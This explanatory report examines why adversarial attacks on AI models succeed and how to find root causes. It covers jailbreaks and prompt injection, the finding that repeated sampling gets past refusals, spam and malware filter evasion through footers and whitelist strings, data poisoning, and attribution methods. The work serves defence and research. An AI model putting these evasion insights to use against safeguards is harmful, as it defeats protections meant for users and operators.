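# Why adversarial attacks on AI models succeed: finding root causes and repairing them

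## What does a success rate leave out?

An adversarial attack manipulates an AI model's input or training data to make the model fail. Spammers reword messages to get past a filter, malware authors pad their programs with harmless text, and chatbot users write prompts to get answers that the developer meant to block. In red teaming, developers and outside testers mount the same attacks to find weaknesses before someone malicious does. They usually report how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded. From these numbers, a developer can learn how often the model failed in that test, but not which property of the model let the attacks succeed, and so not what to repair.

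### Models, features and attacks

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. In the simplest case, a classifier learns from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. In both cases, training favours whatever scores well on the training data, which does not guarantee that the model reaches its output for a reason a person would accept.

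A feature is any property of an input that a model can use to make a prediction, whether or not a person would notice it. In an email it might be a word, the sender's domain or the number of links; in a photograph, the shape of an ear or a faint texture in the background. Some features, called spurious cues, go with the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris note in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that such correlations often improve a model's accuracy but also give an adversary something to exploit. A model over-relies on a feature when it gives the feature so much weight that changing it alone changes the output, even though the right answer stays the same, and an attacker then only has to supply that feature.

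*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks on a finished model from attacks during training. In evasion, an attack on a finished model, the attacker alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, researchers changed stop signs so that vision systems labelled them as speed limit signs. Similar attacks on language models include jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction from someone with authority, such as a sentence planted in a web page that a chatbot is summarising. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of a prompt injection.

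Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning from its conversations, and Twitter users fed it material until it produced racist tweets. The timing matters for diagnosis because testers have the manipulated input after an evasion attack, whereas poisoned data may be hidden among millions of training examples that nobody has looked at.

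### Two filters with the same score

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the failure the attacker wanted. Consider two imaginary spam filters. Testers send each filter the same 100 disguised spam messages, and each lets 40 through. Filter A lets 36 of its 40 through because they carry a confidentiality footer of the kind that company lawyers attach to email. The other four have separate explanations. No single weakness explains more than two of Filter B's 40 failures. Misspelt words account for two, for example, and text inside images for another two.

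Both filters have an attack success rate of 40%. If the developers of filter A remove its dependence on the footer and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 4%. Repairing filter B's largest single weakness only lowers its rate to 38%, so its developers would probably do better to rethink the training data as a whole or put a second check behind the filter.

The danger also differs. Suppose that 40 of the 100 messages carried the footer. Filter A then failed on 36 of those 40, so a spammer who has learned the trick succeeds nine times in ten, compared with four in ten overall. The overall rate depends on the mix of attacks the testers happened to send, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to that mix. Published research has the same gap. Amich and Eshete (2021) argue in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* that an aggregate rate doesn't show how individual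 feature changes contributed to the wrong predictions.

### When two rates do not compare

Success rates often cannot even rank models or attacks reliably. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the prospects of future patients. That probability depends on the attacker's goal, the conditions the attacker works under, and what counts as success. Two tests that differ in any of these estimate different quantities, and a larger sample does not make their rates comparable.

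Take the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues proposed a jailbreak that only varies the settings by which a language model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for an established method that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. But their own method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the rival method had one. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392 that comes to 0.98. A request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 therefore almost always counts as a success. (The term itself misleads a little, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out: such rates count goals that the attacker reached, not attacks that worked.)

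They reran the experiment on Llama 2 chat models with the original 100 requests. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. With 49 responses per request, counting a request as a success if any response succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. They then sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a high level of randomness. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues had measured 31% on that model for a single undisguised try and 88% for the best jailbreak. The two studies used different judges of success, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but plain repetition seems to work nearly as well as an elaborate attack.

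A tester looking for the cause of a successful attack may take an elaborate prompt that worked on the fortieth try and search it for the phrase that made it work. There may be no such phrase, because the plain request might also have worked within forty tries.

Goals vary just as much. The 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, but one was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" The study reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten requests in that category clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A model that answers a harmless question has not failed, so an analyst who looks for the cause of a failure there is wasting time.

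Then there is the judge, the person or (more often) program that decides whether a response counts as a success. Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some real successes, and they count some failed attacks as successes. If *α* is the true success probability, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, *α* = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates still come out at 0.46 and 0.60. Working backwards, the judge must catch 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly count 16% of failed attacks, against 90% and 30% on the second. The problem is not only theoretical. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their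 judges frequently marked a safe behaviour peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely saw with other models.

The success rate also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

A success rate is most useful for comparing a model before and after a single change, using the same goals, attempts and judge. Even then, someone has to recheck the judge, because the repaired model may word its refusals differently and lead the judge to make different mistakes.

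### From a failure to its cause

A root cause is the property of the data, training or design without which the attack would have failed. You can test whether a property is the root cause by changing it and checking whether the attack still succeeds.

Testers begin by reproducing the failure. For a spam filter, one rerun is normally enough, since the same message gets the same verdict. A language model's output is usually partly random, so testers need to measure how often the attack works. If it works 1% of the time, they need about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once more.

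Next they reduce the attack to the smallest change that still causes the failure. They start with a disguised message that got through and undo its differences from a blocked plain version one at a time. Restoring the original spelling makes no difference, nor does restoring the subject line, but the filter blocks the message when they delete the footer. Undoing the changes in a particular order can give a misleading result, because two changes may each be enough on their own or may work only together, so the test is worth repeating from another starting point.

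The testers now hypothesize that the filter treats the footer as strong evidence of legitimate mail. They check this with a counterfactual test, which means changing one feature, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. They might add the footer to 100 spam messages that the filter currently blocks, and add different text of the same length to another copy of each, in case the extra length alone gets messages through. If most of the messages with the footer get through and few with the substitute text do, the result supports the hypothesis.

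That establishes that the footer was the immediate cause of these flipped verdicts, but not why the filter gave it so much weight. The reason is probably that the footer appeared on thousands of legitimate messages and almost no spam in the training data. The developers can check this too, by adding the footer to spam in the training set, retraining the filter, and running the attack again.

The repair depends on which of the two causes the developers address. Stripping footers from incoming mail would take an afternoon and stop this attack. But the training data would still link the marks of corporate email with safety, so the next version of the filter might well rely on a logo or a job title instead. Developers can keep looking for deeper causes, such as why nobody collected spam with footers, but in practice they stop at one they can change.

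The deeper cause of an attack's success can lie outside the data. Raff and colleagues describe the case of Cylance, a commercial antivirus product that combined a learned detector with a whitelist meant to prevent false alarms. Outsiders could work out the whitelist from the product, which classified malicious files as benign if they contained strings from it. The strings were the immediate cause, but the deeper cause was a design decision about false alarms, which cleaner training data would probably not have changed. Researchers had described much the same weakness in spam filters in 2005, and Raff and colleagues suggest that better literature might have helped. Unlike a success rate, a cause found in spam filters can also apply to malware detectors.

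Retesting a repaired system requires new attacks. Rerunning the old 100 messages shows only that those messages no longer work; a filter that now ignores one footer may still respond to a reworded one. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They observe that new defences often appear very powerful but quickly turn out to fail against unforeseen types of attack.

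### What official guidance expects

The NIST taxonomy offers little on causes. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of these categories describe the attacker rather than the weakness in the model. When they discuss evaluation, they call published results "routinely incomparable" and recommend standard benchmarks and tougher testing of defences, but do not ask for an account of why an attack worked. NIST's guidance is voluntary in any case.

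The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, but only after serious incidents. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Providers who sign it commit to reporting serious incidents involving their models, such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach, to the EU's AI Office. Their reports must include a root cause analysis that covers the outputs behind the incident, the factors that contributed to them, the inputs used, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The first report is normally due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but providers can submit the analysis as late as the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

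A jailbreak that succeeds only in testing causes no such incident. For the evaluations that providers document when they release a model, the code has a different list: the results, how the provider ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This list does not include an explanation of why an attack succeeded.

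## Did the attack exploit a pattern in the data or a fault in one model?

Filter A let spam through because of a pattern in its training data. A second filter trained on the same mail would probably also have learned to treat footers as evidence that a message was legitimate, so retraining from scratch would not have helped. An attack can also succeed because of an accident in one trained model, and then retraining may be enough. A developer therefore needs to identify the cause to choose the right repair. Since 2019, researchers have argued over which of the two causes explains the best-known attacks on image classifiers.

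These attacks change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. In a standard example from *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, a neural network classified a photograph of a yellow school bus as an ostrich after researchers at Google adjusted its pixels. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and trucks, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. Each colour value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, and an attack strength of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most favours the wrong class, without exceeding the limit.

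### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced these attacks to the data. For a task with two classes, they write the label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature is a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* > 0, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*,

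where E is the average over the data. The feature then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* > 0, if it still points the right way after an attacker has made the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*.

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every *γ* ≥ 0. Suppose a faint texture scores 0.6 on the first average and the attacker can lower that score by 1. Under attack it scores −0.4, so it favours the wrong class. The shape of an ear might score 0.9 and fall by only 0.1, to 0.8. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier will use the texture as readily as the ear shape.

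To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. For each training image, they picked a different class as the target, changed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. They picked the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that, for example, every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

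The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6%. The fixed rule is the harder test because a classifier that had learned from the visible animal would call a test photograph of a deer "dog" and be wrong almost every time. To get 43.7% right, the classifier must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned must also hold for unattacked photographs.

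This also suggests why attacks transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one model often fools another. Models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-rule images by attacking a model called ResNet-50, then trained five architectures on them. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often attacks on ResNet-50 transferred to ordinary models of that architecture.

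The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes cases that can't explain the experiment's result. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one satisfies the definition. An attack on such a combination flips only the useless part. If the experiment's attacks had done only this, a classifier trained on the fixed-rule images would have learned nothing useful, but it did learn something useful.

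### Attacks that fool one model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for attacks that don't exploit a pattern in the data. He trained one classifier as the victim and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for changes that would fool the victim while the other ten still gave the right answer. At a strength of 8/255, this succeeded on 98.6% of images, about as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). A newly trained classifier that wasn't used in the search assigned the target class to 52.1% of the PGD images and 0.8% of his.

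He also repeated the fixed-rule experiment, using different settings from the original. A classifier trained on ordinary attacks was 23.7% accurate on correctly labelled test images, while one trained on the non-transferring attacks was 2.5% accurate. The second classifier had mostly learned to match the visible animal with its wrong label, so it had learned nothing about real photographs from the tiny changes.

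The weakness in Nakkiran's other example has a known cause. The images are all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can tell the images apart despite changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A network he trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. But once it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. Memorising the wrong labels made it fragile, and a developer could prevent that by correcting the labels or stopping the training earlier.

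The researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In their *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some attacks exploit faults in a model, and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that the fragile features would remain even if every such fault were removed. They also count Nakkiran's result in their favour, because a new classifier learned nothing from the attacks that did not transfer.

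In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection, that a feature that helps a classifier match labels may still be useless for anything else. They made one set of images containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, and trained models on each set in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each model had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on natural images.

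Ilyas and colleagues considered only training with labels, where robust and non-robust features looked almost equally useful, scoring 0.854 and 0.823. Across four training methods, the lowest score on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained the same way, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts" rather than real features.

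This matters less than it seems to for someone defending an ordinary classifier, because the classifier relies on these fragile features, which predict the labels of new photographs and which an attacker can reverse. Switching to another training method doesn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues trained a model by picture-matching on the supposedly robust images, its accuracy under a strong attack was only 0.23%. But their result shows that a fragile feature depends on the training method as well as the data, so editing the data may not be enough to remove it.

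### Measuring how far an attack moves retrained copies

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of attack exist, but a tester needs to know which kind each successful attack is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) turned Nakkiran's use of extra copies into a measurement. They train four copies of the attacked model with the same design, data and settings but different random starting weights. The copies' outputs should also change if the attack changed a feature that any such model would learn from the data, but hardly at all if it exploited a fault specific to the original model's weights.

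For each successful attack, they give the copies the original image *x* and the altered image *x′*, and average the class probabilities that the copies produce for each. They measure the gap between the two averages by the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and, in the usual scaling, 1 for sets with no overlap. Some models are more confident than others and so produce larger gaps everywhere. Crawford and colleagues therefore divide by the typical gap between unaltered images of the two classes involved:

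score = JS(average output on *x*, average output on *x′*) ÷ typical JS between the two classes.

An imaginary classifier labels photographs as "cat" or "dog". For one photograph of a cat, the copies give an average probability of 95% for "cat". For a typical dog, they give 5%. The distance between those two outputs is 0.84. An attacker makes two altered versions of the cat photograph, both of which the attacked model labels "dog". On the first, the copies' average drops only to 94%, a distance of 0.02 from their original output. The score is 0.02 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.02, so the attack found a fault peculiar to one model. On the second, the average drops to 20%. The distance is 0.69 and the score is 0.82, which means the alteration changed the copies' output nearly as much as replacing the cat with a typical dog would.

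Two checks support this reading of the score. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with ordinary attacks, the new classifier reached 62.0% accuracy on normal test images when the attack targets were random and 33.4% when they were fixed. With attacks built not to transfer, it reached 11.3% and 7.8%, roughly what guessing would give. They also applied the small random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to the attacked images. Ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time, while attacks built not to transfer produced it only 3.9% of the time and the right answer 85.7% of the time.

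They then measured the attacks that PGD finds on CIFAR-10. The table shows the model's accuracy under attack and the share of successful attacks that score below 0.05, for a standard model and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is explained below.

| Attack strength | Standard: accuracy | Standard: score below 0.05 | SAM: accuracy | SAM: score below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
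| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

At the lowest attack strength, about half the successful attacks on the standard model exploit faults specific to that model, but at 8/255 almost none do. Model-specific faults often take a smaller change to exploit, and once the attacker can make changes large enough to alter the shared features, PGD alters those instead. Crawford and colleagues find this unsurprising because predictive features influence a model most during training, and PGD follows the directions the model has learned.

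The 0.1% covers only the attacks that PGD finds, though. Nakkiran's attacks succeeded on 98.6% of images at the same strength without transferring to other models. A developer who repaired only the fragile features could therefore leave the model vulnerable to many attacks found by other search methods.

### Why a smoother model keeps its fragile features

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Sharpness-aware minimization asks for more: the loss should stay low even when someone shifts all the weights slightly. If *w* stands for the weights and *L* for the loss, training looks for the *w* that minimises

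max over small *e* of *L*(*w* + *e*).

Adversarial training, covered in a later section, has a similar formula but shifts the input image instead of the weights. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported that SAM makes models harder to attack without the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training causes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, suggested that SAM might do this by leading models to learn more robust features.

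Crawford and colleagues tested that explanation, and it failed. They measured the smallest change to an image that moves the copies' shared features enough to fool the model, on a scale where a colour value runs from 0 to 1. The change averaged 0.013, or about 3/255, for both the standard CIFAR-10 model and the SAM model. For an adversarially trained model it averaged 0.051, about four times as much. SAM did not help on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, either (0.019, against 0.021 for the standard model).

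SAM does remove the model-specific faults. At an attack strength of 1/255, the standard model is wrong on 33.5 images in 100 and the SAM model on 20.9, including a few that the models get wrong without any attack. On a rough count, which assumes that the shares in the table apply to all these errors, those scoring below 0.05 fall from about 17 to about 2 and account for the whole improvement, while the rest rise from about 16 to about 19.

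The shape of the loss helps to explain this. When Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around altered images, those that exploited a model-specific fault sat in a narrow pit, which a small random nudge was enough to leave. Those that exploited a shared feature sat in a basin about as broad as that of a natural photograph. A small shift in a network's first layer of weights can affect the later layers in much the same way as a small shift in the image, so it makes sense that training against weight shifts would also smooth out narrow pits in the loss around images. A fragile feature that predicts the label survives this training because it lowers the loss for slightly different weights too.

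If most of the successful attacks on a model score low, SAM is a sensible repair to try. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models should also help, at least until an attacker searches for attacks against all of them at once. If most score high, neither repair is likely to help much, and the developer has to change which features the model learns. At 5/255, the SAM model is right on 0.7% of images, the same as the standard model.

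Filtering the training data changes the features a model learns less effectively than one might hope. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained model to make a "robust" version of the training set, so that ordinary training on it would yield a robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained model kept 61.6%. Only 6.4% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.05, which suggests that the new classifier had learned fragile features from the filtered images. Li and colleagues had instead taken such gaps in accuracy as a sign that robust features are not enough.

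### What the score can miss

These results come from two datasets of small images and two networks from the same family, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. The method also assumes that copies trained from different random starts learn the same features. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets, especially where performance varies a lot between training runs. If only one copy in five learned a real pattern in the data, that pattern would look like a fault in the copy. The opposite error is also possible because the copies share a training set. If that set contains wrong labels, as in Nakkiran's black and white squares, the copies may all memorise the same ones and share the resulting weakness. The two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum, so the 0.05 threshold is a cutoff chosen for convenience.

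The score also doesn't show where the weakness is. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for it inside a single model. They ran an ordinary image through a CIFAR-10 classifier and replaced the output of a few first-layer channels, each of which responds to one simple visual pattern, with the output from the attacked version of the image. Replacing three particular channels out of 16 cut accuracy by up to 98%, while replacing most other sets of three made little difference. Three different attacks depended on the same channels. A developer can use this method to find vulnerable channels, but would have to compare other copies of the model to learn whether a channel carries a fragile feature that every copy learns or an oddity of one model.

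### Many features sharing the same neurons

A more recent account starts from how a network stores its features. A network often represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction across many neurons and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition. It works because most features are absent from most images, so the overlaps seldom matter. But they mean that the network's reading of one feature picks up traces of others:

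reading of feature *j* = *a*ⱼ + sum over the other features *i* of (*a*ᵢ × overlap of *i* and *j*),

where *a* is how strongly a feature is present. Suppose that a feature overlaps with fifty others by 0.1 each. An attacker who raises each of the fifty by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, without touching the feature itself. To a person, fifty faint and unrelated changes would look like noise, as these attacks generally do.

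Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found in very small networks that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also found signs of this connection in ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet, but they had no way to change superposition directly in a model of that size, so they could not say how much of its vulnerability superposition explained.

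Superposition can be compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features, which left fewer features to overlap. This result links the two accounts, but the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, so this was an easy case.

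*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that superposition isn't the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability. It measures superposition by estimating how many features a network represents per neuron. On simple tasks, when the network has neurons to spare, adversarial training can raise this number while making the network more robust. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, the number fell, which may be why Gorton and Lewis saw it fall on ImageNet.

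Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause. They built an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any change to the input. The network was vulnerable when it had fewer neurons than classes, but when it had as many neurons as classes, none of 1,000 attempts at each attack strength succeeded. Their evidence from image classifiers is less direct. They put a narrow layer before the output and checked whether the overlaps between classes there predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two neurons in that layer and 0.16 with ten. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural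 Networks*, note that this measures overlaps only in the output layer, not among features recovered from earlier layers.

A high ensemble score rules out an accident of one model, but it does not show whether the cause is the data or a design that all the copies share. In the artificial task, when the inputs were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their overlaps differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When Stevinson and colleagues made the inputs strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. The networks were vulnerable because they had too few neurons, and giving them more removed the problem. But attacks like these would presumably get a high score, and a tester might blame fragile features in the data. To find the cause, the tester would have to train a second set of copies with a wider layer and see whether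 the attack still works.

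## How do testers find the input features an attack exploited?

When retrained copies of a model fail on the same attack, the attack probably exploited a feature that all of them learned. The developer still has to find out which feature it was. Attribution is the quickest method: it gives each feature of one input a score for how much it contributed to the output, but the score is only an estimate. Screening compares the model's answers on real examples with and without a suspected cue. A counterfactual test changes the cue itself and gives the strongest evidence. (Activation patching, which a later section covers, applies the same idea to a model's internal state.)

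### How LIME and SHAP score features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced an attribution method called LIME that works on any classifier. To explain the verdict on one email, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores:

score ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

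Here *z*₁ is 1 if a copy still contains the first word and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other words. The weight *w*₁ estimates how much the first word raises the score of emails similar to this one. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and LIME keeps only a few words in the result so that a person can read it. For an image, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

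Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who knew this could probably have pushed a post towards "Atheism" by adding a few such words.

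LIME's weighted sum is a poor description of a model whose output changes abruptly even among very similar inputs. Greying out patches also cannot expose a cue that covers the whole picture, such as a sepia tone that makes a model label photographs "retro".

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores input features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a spam filter gives a message a 0.1 probability of being legitimate with neither a legal footer nor a personal greeting, 0.5 with only the footer, 0.2 with only the greeting, and 0.9 with both. The footer raises the probability by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added after the greeting, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.55. The greeting raises it by 0.1 or 0.4, which average to a score of 0.25. The two scores sum to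 0.8, the total increase from 0.1 to 0.9.

With *M* features, the score of feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *M*!] × [*f*(*S* plus *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every set of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in it and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other set of additive scores meets three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution at least as large in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all of these.

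*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the uniqueness result doesn't settle what "absent" means, although the choice affects the scores. Most models need a value for every feature, so SHAP software fills in absent features with values from other examples, often assuming that features vary independently. If nearly every footer in the training mail came from a law firm's address, this assumption will lead the software to test the filter on emails that combine those footers with addresses that never send them.

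### Did the changed features produce the error?

Amich and Eshete used both methods to check whether the features an attacker changed were the ones that explained the wrong answer. They attacked eight models. Five classified Windows programs as malicious or benign by how they behaved when run, two did so by properties of the program file, using the EMBER dataset, and one read handwritten digits. The attack on the malware classifiers kept adding or altering features, such as calls to the operating system, until the model labelled the program benign. The attack on the digit model added noise to the background.

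For each successful attack, Amich and Eshete calculated roughly what share of the changed features pushed towards a wrong answer. If an attacker adds ten system calls to malware and LIME shows that four push towards "benign", five push towards "malware" and one has no effect, the share is 40%. They counted an attack as weakly correlated with its changes if the share was below half. On average, 45% of the successful attacks on a model were weakly correlated, and 36% of the changed features pushed towards the correct answer.

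The averages hide large differences between models. Only 3% to 5% of the successful attacks on the two EMBER models were weakly correlated, but the figure was about two thirds for four of the five behaviour-based models. On one of those four, a random forest, 61% of the changes pushed towards the correct answer. Success rates did not reveal these differences. The attack cut a behaviour-based neural network's accuracy by 90 percentage points, although 65% of its successes were weakly correlated. It cut the accuracy of an EMBER model built from decision trees by only 41 points, with 5% weakly correlated.

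A tester therefore should not treat every change in a successful attack as a weakness. A developer who trained the malware detector to ignore all ten system calls would spend half the effort on calls that already make the detector more likely to flag the malware. The success rate may also understate the danger, because an attacker who drops the changes that backfire might succeed more often.

Even when the correlation is weak, the changes together must have caused the error, because nothing else about the input was different. The measure counts the direction of each change and ignores its size, so if one system call with a large weight outweighs nine that push slightly the other way, the attack counts as weakly correlated even though its cause is obvious. LIME's weights can also be wrong. The sensible way to use such a list is to undo the changed features with the largest weights one at a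 time.

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Attacks in Software Analytics via Machine Learning Explainability*, came closer to such a test. They attacked models that did tasks such as predicting whether a code change would introduce a bug. Changing only the one to three features that an attribution method ranked highest made up to 86.6% of the previously correct predictions wrong, so attribution can evidently find features that control the output. However, 86.6% was the highest result across six datasets and seven models, and the researchers changed the numbers that describe the code rather than the code itself.

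### Maps that barely depend on the model

For images, testers usually display attribution scores as a map that highlights the most important pixels. A map that convincingly highlights the animal in a picture might look the same whatever the model had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains what the network learned should then change completely.

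Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. GradCAM maps did change, and so did plain gradient maps, which show how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the difference. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, and some of the maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

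*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the ranking of methods, reporting that sanity-check results depend on the task and data. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passes when each image contains several objects and only one of them determines the label. A method that fails the check may therefore still suit some uses, and testers can run the same check on their own model before relying on the method's maps.

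### Sorting thousands of maps

Even a faithful map explains only one output. A tester who looks at twenty maps could miss a cue that appears in one training image in fifty. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to search whole datasets. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

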